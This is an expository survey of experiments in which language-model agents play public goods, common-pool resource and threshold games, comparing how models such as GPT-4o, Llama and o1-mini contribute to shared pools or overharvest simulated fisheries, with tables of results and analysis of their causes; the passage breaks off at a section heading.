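# Whether language-model agents cooperate when asked to contribute, compared with when they extract from a shared resource

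## Contributing to a common good and drawing down a shared resource

Groups of language models put in charge of a renewable resource, such as a simulated lake of fish, often use it up. It is an open question whether they cooperate better when cooperating means contributing to a common good. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) called contributing the inverse of extracting and wondered whether the tendencies that undermine cooperation in one setting might support it in the other.

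Both settings are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off if everyone does. The psychologist Robyn Dawes defined the term more strictly in 1980, requiring that the selfish option be the best one whatever the others do. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) requires only that the selfish option be tempting at times, so it includes situations where a player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Several of the games below would meet only this broader definition. In a contributive, or give-some, dilemma, cooperating means contributing to a common good. In an extractive, or take-some, dilemma, it means taking less from a shared resource.

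### How a language model plays a game

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue the text it receives. To use it as an agent, the experimenters' software sends it the rules and the history of play, then reads a number or an action from the reply. The software does this for every player, calculates the payoffs and adds the results to the history for the next round. The agent's only information about earlier rounds comes from the text it is sent.

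The prompt in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes the complete game in a few lines: N fishermen share a lake, each may catch between 0 and 5 fish, everyone gets nothing if the total catch exceeds 3N, and the goal is to maximise one's own final payout. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no such goal. Their agents got the rules, their own last five rounds and anonymous records of the other players, and had to return a number with a short justification. The prompts in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) list every past contribution but no running total, so an agent that needs the total has to add it up.

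Some designs depart further from the one-number-per-round pattern. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the agents talk to one another in ordinary language after each harvest. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each model writes a strategy once and turns it into computer code, which then plays all the rounds.

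The payoffs are only numbers in the text. In this literature, a "selfish" choice is one that maximises the player's own total, whatever goes on inside the model.

### The public goods game

The standard contributive dilemma is the public goods game. Each of N players receives an endowment of e tokens and decides how many of them, c_i, to pay into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by a factor α and divide the result equally among all N players, whoever paid. Player i then holds

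π_i = (e − c_i) + (α/N)·Σc_j, where 1 < α < N.

The first part is what the player kept. The second is an equal share of the enlarged pool.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave seven players 20 tokens each and set the multiplier α to 1.6. If all seven contribute everything, the pool of 140 grows to 224 and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other six contribute theirs, the pool of 120 grows to 192 and each of the seven gets about 27.4. The seventh player also has the 20 tokens they kept, so they end with about 47.4. Contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others provide is called free-riding.

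The size of the temptation to keep one's tokens depends on the marginal per-capita return, which is what a contributor gets back from each token contributed. Here it is 1.6/7, or about 0.23. A player who contributes one token loses 0.77 of it, while the seven players together receive 1.6. The loss is the same however much the others give, so a selfish player always does best by contributing nothing. For the game to be a dilemma, the return to the contributor has to be below 1, or everyone would contribute out of self-interest, and the return to the whole group has to be above 1, or contributing would be a waste. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) builds its two-player version directly from these two conditions.

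A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game's only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing. The social optimum, the set of choices with the highest total payoff for the group, is for everyone to contribute everything.

Most experiments repeat the game over several rounds. Repetition can give even a selfish player a reason to contribute if the partners are conditional cooperators, who give as long as enough others do. That reason depends entirely on how the partners react, because the pool itself starts empty every round.

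### The common-pool resource game

In the usual extractive game something does carry over. The players harvest from a common stock, and what they leave behind grows back, up to a limit. Write S_t for the stock at the start of round t, H_t for the total harvest, G for the regrowth, K for the most the resource can hold and S_c for the level at which it collapses. The next round then starts with

S_{t+1} = min(K, S_t − H_t + G) if S_t − H_t is above S_c, and 0 otherwise.

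Abels and colleagues use a rule of this form. In Piatti and colleagues' fishery, five fishers share a lake, and the fish they leave each month double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently.

If each of the five fishers takes 10 tons a month, the 50 tons left in the water double to 100, and they can continue indefinitely. If each takes 20 tons, the lake is empty after one month. If each takes 11 tons, the stock at the start of successive months is 100, 90, 70 and 30 tons, and in the fourth month the lake can no longer supply the 55 tons they want. Each fisher finishes with 39 tons, compared with the 120 they would have caught by taking 10 tons a month over the full twelve-month run.

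Piatti and colleagues note that even a purely selfish agent, if it cares about its long-term reward, has to weigh its catch now against its catch later. How much the future should count depends on the other fishers. Suppose four of them take 10 tons every month, and the fifth cares only about its own catch. It could take all the remaining 60 tons in the first month and nothing afterward. Or it could take 10 tons a month, which would bring its total above 60 in the seventh month. If it knows that the twelfth month is the last, its best plan is to take 10 tons a month for eleven months and 60 in the twelfth, for a total of 170. Before the twelfth month, each ton it takes above 10 reduces the next month's stock by two tons.

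The last month is an exception because the resource cannot regrow after it. For the same reason, a group in Willis and colleagues' resource game gets the highest possible total if everyone shows restraint until the final round and the group then harvests everything left. A group that empties the stock at the end has therefore not necessarily failed.

A selfish fisher has less reason to leave fish in the lake if the other four are about to take as much as they can. A ton left in the lake becomes two, but if all five then divide the stock equally, the fisher who left it gets back only 0.4 tons. That marginal per-capita return is below 1, as in a public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 2. If five selfish players all know which month is last, this reasoning can lead them to deplete the stock. Everyone will take as much as possible in month twelve, so each does better by taking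 as much as possible in month eleven too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

A selfish player's best harvest depends on what it expects of the others and on its planning horizon, the number of future rounds it takes into account. A player with steady partners and a long horizon holds back, but one that considers only the current month takes all it can, however steady its partners are. In a public goods game played once, the selfish contribution is always zero, regardless of either factor.

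Some extraction games last only one round. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026), four players each choose once how many tokens to take from a shared resource, between 0 and 30. Each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X, where X is the total the group takes. The social optimum is 11.5 tokens each, which earns each player about 13.2. In the Nash equilibrium, each player takes about 18.4 tokens and earns only about 8.5. Even a selfish player stops well short of 30, because beyond some point taking another token reduces the value of the player's other tokens by more than the extra token is worth.

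The selfish answer in this game is 18.4, which is in the middle of the scale and takes some algebra to find, whereas in the linear public goods game it is zero, the bottom of the scale. An agent that miscalculates can end up on either side of 18.4, but in the public goods game it can only err by giving too much, which looks like generosity to an observer.

### Goods that need a minimum

With a threshold public good, a group obtains a common good or avoids a loss only if total contributions reach a set level. In the version that Montero-Porras and colleagues use, each of four players can contribute up to 30 tokens, and the target is 60. If the group falls short, players lose what they contributed. A player who expects 45 tokens from the other three has good reason to add the missing 15. One who expects nothing from them should give nothing, since even the maximum of 30 would fall short and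 be lost. Free-riding is still tempting if the others might cover the whole 60, but much of the difficulty is coordination, because the players have to form matching expectations without being able to check them.

The best-known game of this type is the collective-risk dilemma, which experimenters present as preventing a disaster. In Huynh and colleagues' version, six players start with 40 units each and may contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. Players keep their remaining units if the pool reaches 120; otherwise, with probability p, they all lose them.

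Huynh and colleagues prove which outcomes are Nash equilibria when players care about expected payoffs and the probability of disaster, p, is less than 1. It is always an equilibrium for nobody to contribute anything. The only other equilibria reach the target of 120 units exactly, with no player contributing more than p times 40 units. Six players can reach the target within that limit only if p is at least one half.

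If a player's five partners each contribute their fair share of 20 units, contributing the last 20 leaves the player with 20 for certain. Contributing nothing leaves the player with 40, but only if disaster does not strike. If the risk of disaster is 90%, contributing nothing is worth 4 units on average, so contributing is better. If the risk is 10%, contributing nothing is worth 36 units on average, so a selfish player does that instead.

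The original experiment had the same structure, with people playing for euros. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that only about half of the groups reached the target even at the 90% risk.

A threshold also changes how much contribution is best for the group. In the linear public goods game, every extra token contributed raises the group's total. In a threshold game, contributions beyond the threshold add nothing, and the group loses most when the pool falls just short. In Willis and colleagues' simplified version, where each player either contributes or does not, the group earns most when exactly the required number contribute and least when one fewer does. A high average contribution is therefore poor evidence that a group succeeded in a threshold game.

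Thresholds can also turn extraction into a coordination problem. In the lake game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, if every fisherman catches 3 fish, the total is exactly at the limit. If anyone catches one more, everyone gets nothing, so no player gains by deviating and the social optimum is a Nash equilibrium. In a group of three or more, everyone catching 5 is also an equilibrium, because no single fisherman can bring the total back within the limit.

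### Provision and appropriation

*Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture in economics, explains that it is hard to keep anyone from using either a public good or a common-pool resource. But one person's use of a common-pool resource leaves less for others, while use of a public good does not. Any number of people can listen to a weather forecast, but a fish that one boat lands is no longer available to the rest.

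*The nature of common pool resource problems*, by Gardner, Ostrom and Walker, separates appropriation problems from provision problems. Appropriation problems concern the flow from a resource, meaning who may take how much of the yield, when, where and with what equipment. Provision problems concern building, maintaining or preserving the stock that produces the yield. On the supply side of provision, users have to contribute something, as when farmers clear a shared irrigation canal. On the demand side, they have to withdraw less so that the resource survives. The paper's example of the demand side is water producers in southern California who draw on groundwater basins beside the ocean. If they pump more than a basin can replace, salt water seeps in and ruins it as a store of drinking water.

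The collapsing fishery is both a provision problem and an appropriation problem, because its users have to divide this month's catch and leave enough fish for the next. Leaving a ton in the water is effectively a contribution, as the return of 0.4 tons showed. Experimenters can also write mirror games, which are a giving game and a taking game with identical payoffs that differ only in how the choice is described.

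Most experiments with language models, however, compare games that differ in much more than the description. Van Lange and colleagues classify social dilemmas by whether people give or take and whether the group feels the consequences immediately or later. Among taking dilemmas, too many commuters in cars cause a traffic jam the same morning, while overfishing ruins the fishing grounds years later. Among giving dilemmas, residents who don't pay towards the town fireworks lose this year's show, while employees who never help new colleagues slowly wear down the company's culture. The usual public goods game involves giving with immediate consequences and the usual fishery game involves taking with delayed ones, so a model that contributes generously and overfishes may be responding to either difference. One-shot games remove the delay but leave other differences. Montero-Porras and colleagues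 caution that their own two games differ in the direction of the action, the shape of the payoffs and the motive on offer, so a contrast between the games cannot be attributed to any one of these.

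## How language-model agents manage a shared resource

The fishery that Piatti and colleagues designed is one of three scenarios in GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Later researchers have reused GovSim's rules or measures, or built their own games in response.

### One month in GovSim

All five agents in a run are copies of one model. Each month starts with the harvest. Each agent receives the rules, its notes from earlier months and the current stock, and it names a catch between 0 and 100 tons without knowing the others' choices. The software then removes the five catches together. If the agents ask for more fish than the lake holds, the software hands the fish out at random, one unit at a time, until none are left.

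The agents then meet. A mayor, whose lines come from the software, reads out how much each fisher caught, and the agents discuss the month until one of them ends the conversation. Each agent writes down anything worth remembering. The number of fish left in the lake then doubles. The first harvest comes before the first meeting, so a group can empty the lake in the first month before it has had a chance to negotiate.

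Under the rules, fishers earn $1,000 per ton of fish, and each aims to maximize long-term income over many months. The rules omit the run's twelve-month limit, so the agents can't reason backward from a known last month. They include a worked example in which the fishers catch a total of 30 tons from a stock of 90, and the remaining 60 grow back to 100.

In the pasture scenario, five shepherds each send between 0 and 100 flocks of sheep to a common pasture with up to 100 hectares of grass. Each flock eats one hectare a month and saves its owner $1,000 in feed. The remaining grass then doubles. In the pollution scenario, five factory owners share a river. Each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of the water, and the unpolluted part doubles at the end of the month. The arithmetic is the same in all three scenarios, so the sustainable harvest from a full stock is always 10 units per agent.

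### Which models kept the resource going

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario. Their tables list sixteen models (the text counts fifteen), all from 2024 or earlier. Eleven never lasted twelve months, and most of those used up the resource in the first month. The table shows how often the other five lasted all twelve.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All runs |
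|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

GPT-4o's 53.3%, the best result, is eight runs out of fifteen.

Results differ sharply between the columns, even though the arithmetic is the same. GPT-4-turbo succeeded in every fishery run but used up the pasture within two months every time. Claude 3 Opus did best in the pasture but ruined the river in the first month of all five runs. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have only one quantity to track, whereas the pasture has both grass and sheep. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why Opus did best in the pasture. At the least, a group's restraint in one scenario doesn't reliably predict its restraint in another.

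Groups that survive don't necessarily do well. Over twelve months, GPT-4o's fishers averaged 71 tons each out of a possible 120, while GPT-4-turbo's averaged 109. A published conversation between GPT-4 agents shows how excessive caution can start. After the group catches 49 tons, one fisher warns that they are close to overfishing, and another proposes a joint limit of 40 tons. But the 51 tons left in the lake are enough to refill it, so the new limit would keep the group's catch 10 tons a month below the sustainable level without any benefit.

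Piatti and colleagues also removed the meetings, using only the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Without discussion, the share of catches above the sustainable level rose by about 22 percentage points. Groups also lasted about one month less on average, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.109). In the fishing scenario, GPT-4o's groups lasted the full twelve months without discussion, and Qwen-110B's lasted 10.2 months, compared with 6.6 with discussion. But in the river scenario, removing discussion reduced GPT-4o's survival from 9.2 months to 2.4.

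### Calculation, prediction or selfishness

The researchers' explanation is that most models fail to work out how greedy harvests affect the group in the long run. To support this, they gave each model four tests of 150 problems per scenario. In the first, the model predicts next month's stock if everyone takes a given amount. In the second, it chooses a catch with no group to talk to. In the third, it calculates the largest sustainable catch, assuming everyone takes the same amount, and in the fourth it does the same calculation without that assumption.

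Models that scored higher on the tests also kept the resource going longer. A linear fit to each test's scores explains 69%, 92%, 76% and 82% of the variation in survival time, in the order of the tests. These figures are less informative than they look, because there are so few models and the stronger ones are better at nearly everything, so almost any test of ability would correlate with survival. The highest figure is for the test of choosing a catch, which is practically the first month of the game, so it mostly confirms that models which overfish in a test also overfish in a simulation. Piatti and colleagues describe the fourth test as one of beliefs about other agents, but a model can pass it by dividing the sustainable total by five, without predicting what any other agent will do.

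The gaps between one model's own scores are better evidence. Llama-3-70B got the sustainable catch right in essentially all of the fishery problems when it could assume equal catches, and in 76% when it couldn't. When asked only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount 4% of the time, and its groups emptied the lake in the first month of every run. In the river scenario, Claude 3 Opus calculated the limit almost perfectly but kept to it in only 10% of its own choices. Calculation is an obstacle for the weakest models, since the three Llama-2 models got the third test right at most 3% of the time. Llama-3-70B and Opus could do the calculation, but they either didn't do it when making their own choices or didn't act on the result.

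A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In moral philosophy, universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues applied this principle by adding a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake will have fewer fish next month. The software sets F to the sustainable amount. On average, the added sentence lengthened survival by four months and raised each agent's total catch by 29 units, excluding two cases in which the groups already survived to the end. Groups of Llama-3-70B agents lasted twelve months instead of one in every run of the fishery and pollution scenarios, but they still used up the pasture in a month. Groups of Llama-2-13B agents didn't last any longer in any scenario.

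The universalization prompt may work mainly by giving agents information, rather than by appealing to their conscience. It does the calculation for them and shows them the result just before they choose. GPT-4o's fishers were already surviving without the prompt, and with it they caught more, 117 tons each instead of 71. A moral appeal would be unlikely to make a cautious group catch more, but the group would do so if it learned that the correct number was higher than its current catch.

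Selfishness alone doesn't explain the failures well. A group that empties the lake in the first month earns each fisher 20 tons on average, compared with 120 for a group that holds back all year, and the agents' stated goal was long-run income. The added sentence also doesn't change any payoff. A selfish agent could still have reason to grab fish early if it expected the others to, and neither experiment rules that out, because neither measures what agents expect of one another. The best-supported explanation is that the agents don't account for regrowth when they decide how much to catch, and that the weakest models also calculate poorly.

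### A replication and a household chore

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again lasted twelve months, and the smaller models from the original study again failed. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models added in this study, took 99.5% of the greatest sustainable catch.

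GPT-4o-mini's agents failed because they divided the whole stock equally when they should have divided only its growth. Each agent caught 20 tons in the first month, exactly a fifth of the fish in the lake. With the universalization sentence, each agent caught exactly 10 tons every month for twelve months.

In mixed groups, one model can influence how another behaves. When four DeepSeek-V3 agents shared the lake with one GPT-4o-mini agent, the GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, then agreed to a 10-ton limit in the discussion and kept to it. Every run lasted twelve months. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three lasted that long. With three, the lake was empty after a month, before any discussion could help. Good partners don't always prevent early collapse, though. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

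Of their additions, the trash scenario is the most relevant to contributive dilemmas. Housemates share a home where trash builds up, and each decides how much to remove, which takes time and effort. If too much accumulates, the house becomes unlivable. Curvo and colleagues describe the scenario as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, but here cooperating means doing something for the group instead of taking less. Of the eleven models they tested on both, three lasted twelve months in every fishery run and eight did so in every trash run. Without the universalization sentence, GPT-4o-mini lasted one month in the fishery and twelve in the trash scenario.

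Curvo and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. They also noticed that agents discussed taking turns in the trash scenario but never in the fishery. People commonly organise chores this way, so the models may have learned this solution from their training text. The result is consistent with agents cooperating better when they contribute than when they extract. But it rests on a few runs per model, and the scenario changed from fishing to trash at the same time as the action changed from extracting to contributing, so the result can't show which change made the difference.

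### Plenty and scarcity

Newer models often do well when the resource is plentiful. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool that doubles each round, up to 120 units, and from which each agent can take up to 30. Of the six models with full results, five (GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o3) kept the pool going for twelve rounds in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two. These rules make restraint easier than GovSim's do, because each agent also earns a share of what the group leaves behind. An agent that leaves 3 units in the pool gives up one point and immediately gets 0.75 of a point back. That may be why GPT-4o-mini succeeded here but emptied the lake in Curvo and colleagues' experiment.

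Agents failed more often in a harder version of the fishery. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added a subsistence requirement of 7 tons a round, and any agent that couldn't meet it from its catch and savings dropped out for good. With a lake of 100 tons, the five agents needed 35 tons a round and could sustainably take 50. Even so, across eight recent models, all five agents survived to the twelfth round in only 52.5% of runs. The rate ranged from 100% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose groups lasted 2.6 rounds on average.

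Most overfishing now comes from moderate catches that add up to too much. In Rehm's runs, a single agent took more than the whole group's sustainable harvest in at most 1.08% of harvests, but with the full lake, the combined catch was too high in about 21% of rounds.

In a second version, the lake's capacity falls step by step to 65 tons, which can supply 32.5 tons a round, slightly less than the five agents need. To all survive, they must save some of the early surplus. Only 5% of groups managed this, and even careful groups failed. GPT-5.4 Mini's total catch in the full lake works out at 35 tons a round, exactly what its agents needed to live on. Its catch in the shrinking lake works out at about the same, but every run ended after eight rounds. Its agents seem to have taken the minimum out of fixed habit, which didn't help once they had to plan ahead.

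*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of scarcity. Each of four agents manages an electricity user that needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) every night and has 7.25 kWh to spare every day. Even with its own surplus, each user is 2.75 kWh short, so the group needs 11 kWh a round from a shared reserve. Agents can switch off part of their demand or give some of their surplus to the reserve, and the utility grid covers anything the reserve can't. They are told to keep their own supply going for as long as the run lasts. They can't talk to one another and don't know that the run has 24 rounds.

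The reserve grows each round by

r·S·(1 − S/K),

where S is the amount in it, K is its capacity (60 kWh at first) and r is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4, and stops when it is empty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand fixed and changed only r, which set the peak growth at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round.

The experiments used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs per condition. When peak growth covered the 11 kWh of demand, all three models kept the reserve at least half full, apart from a negligible shortfall for Gemini. When peak growth was below demand, all three drew the reserve down. With a peak of 9.17 kWh, the agents practically emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. They could have prevented this by each giving up less than half a kilowatt-hour a round, which would have closed the gap between demand and peak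 growth.

To find out whether self-interest made this inevitable, the researchers calculated what purely self-interested users would do if they stuck to a fixed rule. The result depends on the discount factor, which is the weight given to service one round later relative to service now. With a discount factor of 0.95, service ten rounds away keeps about 60% of its weight, and self-interested users preserve the reserve under every condition. With 0.90, it keeps about 35%, and they drain the reserve when it is scarce.

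The models behaved like the less patient users. At the greatest scarcity, Grok-4.3's reserve was on average 58% below the half-full level, the same as the calculated figure for a discount factor of 0.90. The other two models had shortfalls of 39% and 46%. Self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion, because sufficiently patient self-interested users would have avoided it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't claim that the models have an internal discount factor. Limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same shortfalls. Having the models reason at greater length didn't settle the cause, since it cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% but made no significant difference to the other two.

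None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. For the models tested, success depends heavily on how much slack the resource has.

### Norms, laws and power

Agents that are told the payoff rule might simply reproduce a strategy from their training text, so Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) left the rule out in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents choose how much effort to put into fishing and must learn the results from experience. Each must eat a fixed amount every round, and a run ends when an agent starves or the fish stock collapses. Agents see how some of the others are doing, can give up some of their own payoff to punish one of them, and propose and vote on a norm for the group.

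Gupta and colleagues started groups with selfish, altruistic or mixed norms and stopped each run at 50 rounds. When fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups raised their effort cautiously over time, lasted longer than groups of the other six models and often reached the limit. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups settled on conservative norms and lasted about 30 rounds, whatever norms they started with. Some groups of smaller models that started out altruistic fished too little and starved. When fish grew back slowly, altruistic norms helped the larger models, but groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting norms. Restraint is therefore useful only in roughly the right amount, and without a stated rule the agents often showed too little or too much.

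Groups that could neither vote on a norm nor learn from one another's results lasted 16.2 rounds, compared with an average of about 21. Voting was more dependable than learning from one another's results. Among groups that started out selfish, those with voting alone lasted 38.2 rounds.

Rehm let agents write binding laws. An agent proposes a law as a short Python program, the software tests it on a copy of the game, and the group votes after seeing a preview of its effects. With a full lake, this raised the share of groups that survived without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 from none to four runs in five. The overall gain is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.211).

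Laws made almost no difference under scarcity. In the harshest version, the lake can supply only 28 tons a round, exactly enough for four agents. The agents saw the problem and often proposed expelling members, but they rarely agreed to it. Across all three versions, 1.6% of expulsions that named someone in the preview passed, compared with 35% of limits on catches. When Rehm had agents vote on variants of one expulsion law, they cast 8% of votes in favour if the preview named the victim, and 55% if the expulsion would only happen later and the ballot named nobody. A starting reserve of 100 units raised survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because it let groups support everyone.

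Unequal power lowers survival rates, the opposite effect to good rules. In Borah's other games, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others have taken. This agent is either a "boss", who has the same limit as everyone else, or a "king", who may take everything that remains. Survival rates were on average 53% lower with a boss than among equals, and 77% lower with a king. GPT-5, which never failed among equals, lasted about four rounds under a king that was also GPT-5. GPT-4o was the only model to survive every run under a king.

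### Tendencies that harm restraint

- Agents leave regrowth out of the decision, even when they can calculate it. Llama-3-70B's test scores show this most clearly, as does its recovery once Piatti and colleagues supplied the answer.
- Agents put present needs ahead of later ones when a resource is scarce. All three models that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested did so, though the cause is unknown.
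- Agents divide the stock fairly when they should divide its growth. The evidence is GPT-4o-mini's first harvest in Curvo and colleagues' fishery, so it comes from a single model.
- Agents may copy whoever is doing well at the moment, and that can be whoever is overfishing. Gupta and colleagues offer this as the reason why groups that learned from one another but had no shared norm lasted only 17.6 rounds.
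- Agents pursue a selfish goal if they have one. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer with instructions to make money and not care about the lake's future, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. All of the damage was in the pasture and pollution scenarios.
- Agents with more power than the rest use it, as the kings in Borah's games did.
- Agents reject rules that would save the group at the expense of a named member, as in Rehm's votes on expulsion.

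## How language-model agents contribute to a common pool

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents chose between two groups every round and decided how much to contribute. Only one group allowed its members to reward or punish each other after contributing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted this design from a 2006 experiment with people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach.

### A choice between two groups

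Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent picks a group and then contributes between 0 and 20 tokens to that group's pool. The software multiplies each pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members, so an agent gets back 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes in a group of seven and 0.80 in a group of two. An agent alone in its group would get back 1.6, so it would have no reason to hold tokens back.

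Every agent then receives another 20 tokens. Agents in the group without sanctions keep them, while those in the sanctioning group can spend some to reward or punish other members. Each token spent on a reward adds one token to the recipient's payoff, and each token spent on punishment removes three. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if all seven contribute everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes.

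The agents can't talk, and the software gives them new identification numbers every round. An agent can therefore punish a low contributor in the same round, but can't identify that member in the next one.

The experiment covered four traditional models and several settings of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

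| Players | Contribution (of 20) | Payoff per round | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | – | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 46.83 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 41.40 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.71 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
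| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 36.95 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.07 | 41.47 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.28 | 43.71 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.49 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

All four traditional models contributed more than any of the reasoning models, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly exceeded the human average. The paper's subtitle calls reasoning models free-riders, which fits o1-mini and o1-preview well but fits o3-mini poorly at low and medium effort, where the agents gave about half their tokens and rarely gave 5 or fewer.

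Llama's agents contributed the most, but GPT-4o's earned the most because Llama's lost more to punishment. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one spent by the punisher and three taken from the target, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. For GPT-4o this gives 48.2, almost exactly what its agents earned. For Llama it gives 51.2, so punishment lowered the average payoff by about 4.4 tokens a round.

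The same calculation explains why o3-mini's payoff fell as its reasoning effort increased, even though its average contribution rose from 9.28 to 11.07 to 12.57. At high effort, punishment reduced each agent's payoff by about 10.6 tokens a round, which left the group with less than the 40 tokens it would have earned by doing nothing.

### Change over the rounds, sanctions and stated reasons

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns over time. All four traditional models became more cooperative. Contributions from o1-mini fell towards zero as its agents left the sanctioning group. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed a nearly fixed amount, typically 10 tokens, whatever happened. At high effort, o3-mini swung between contributing and free-riding, as did o1-preview.

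People in the 2006 experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite, and GPT-4o almost never punished. The researchers doubt whether the models understand deterrence. But because punishment is costly, a group that can sustain contributions with rewards is better off than one that punishes.

Punishment can lower contributions when agents can't also reward each other. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, play a four-player game with and without the option to punish. The option lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment, whereas it raises contributions in human experiments. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on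 punishment and didn't change in the two that never punished.

To study motives, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the justification for each decision, with 15 types of reason and several allowed per text. Economic reasons, such as maximising one's payoff, appeared in 86% of contribution decisions by the four increasingly cooperative models and 92% of those by o1-mini. The difference was far larger for appeals to cooperation, which appeared in 91.5% of the four models' decisions and 28.1% of o1-mini's. Free-riding was an explicit aim in 0.1% of the four models' decisions and 28.3% of o1-mini's.

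These justifications don't establish why a model contributes. One from Llama describes giving all 20 tokens as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, each token contributed returns only 0.23 to the contributor, so giving all 20 could maximize Llama's payoff only if high contributions also attract rewards, which the justification mentions. A model can therefore contribute everything because it wants rewards or miscalculates, as well as out of concern for the group. The justification is also text the model generated, and may not describe what determined the size of the contribution.

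### How far the result reaches

Most of the figures are averages over five runs, but the researchers ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once each because of their cost. Those are the only two cases of the unstable pattern, and the o3-mini run is also the top of that model's rising series. The games were run between January and March 2025, mostly on models from 2024.

The researchers also varied the multiplier, the endowment and the terms of punishment for Llama and o1-mini, with a single run per variation. Llama's agents contributed about 94% of their tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5. Contributions from o1-mini fell from 27% at the original multiplier to 7% at the higher multiplier of 2.5. When the prompt described the game as a community project, o1-mini's rate of free-riding fell from 69% to 46%, while Llama's behaviour hardly changed.

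Two omissions matter more for comparing contributing with extracting. Sanctions were available in every run, so the experiment doesn't show what these models contribute in a public goods game without them. The agents also never managed a shared resource, so the data don't test the researchers' conjecture about opposite tendencies in the two settings.

Results from other designs suggest that the first omission is serious. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 72% of its tokens here. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) found that it contributed under 3% in a two-player game without sanctions, even though its partner gave everything each round. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94% here and 45% in that game. Contributions therefore depend on the design as well as the model, but sanctions may not account for the whole gap, because the experiments also differ in group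 size and partners, and the second used a later version of DeepSeek-V3.

### Starting near half

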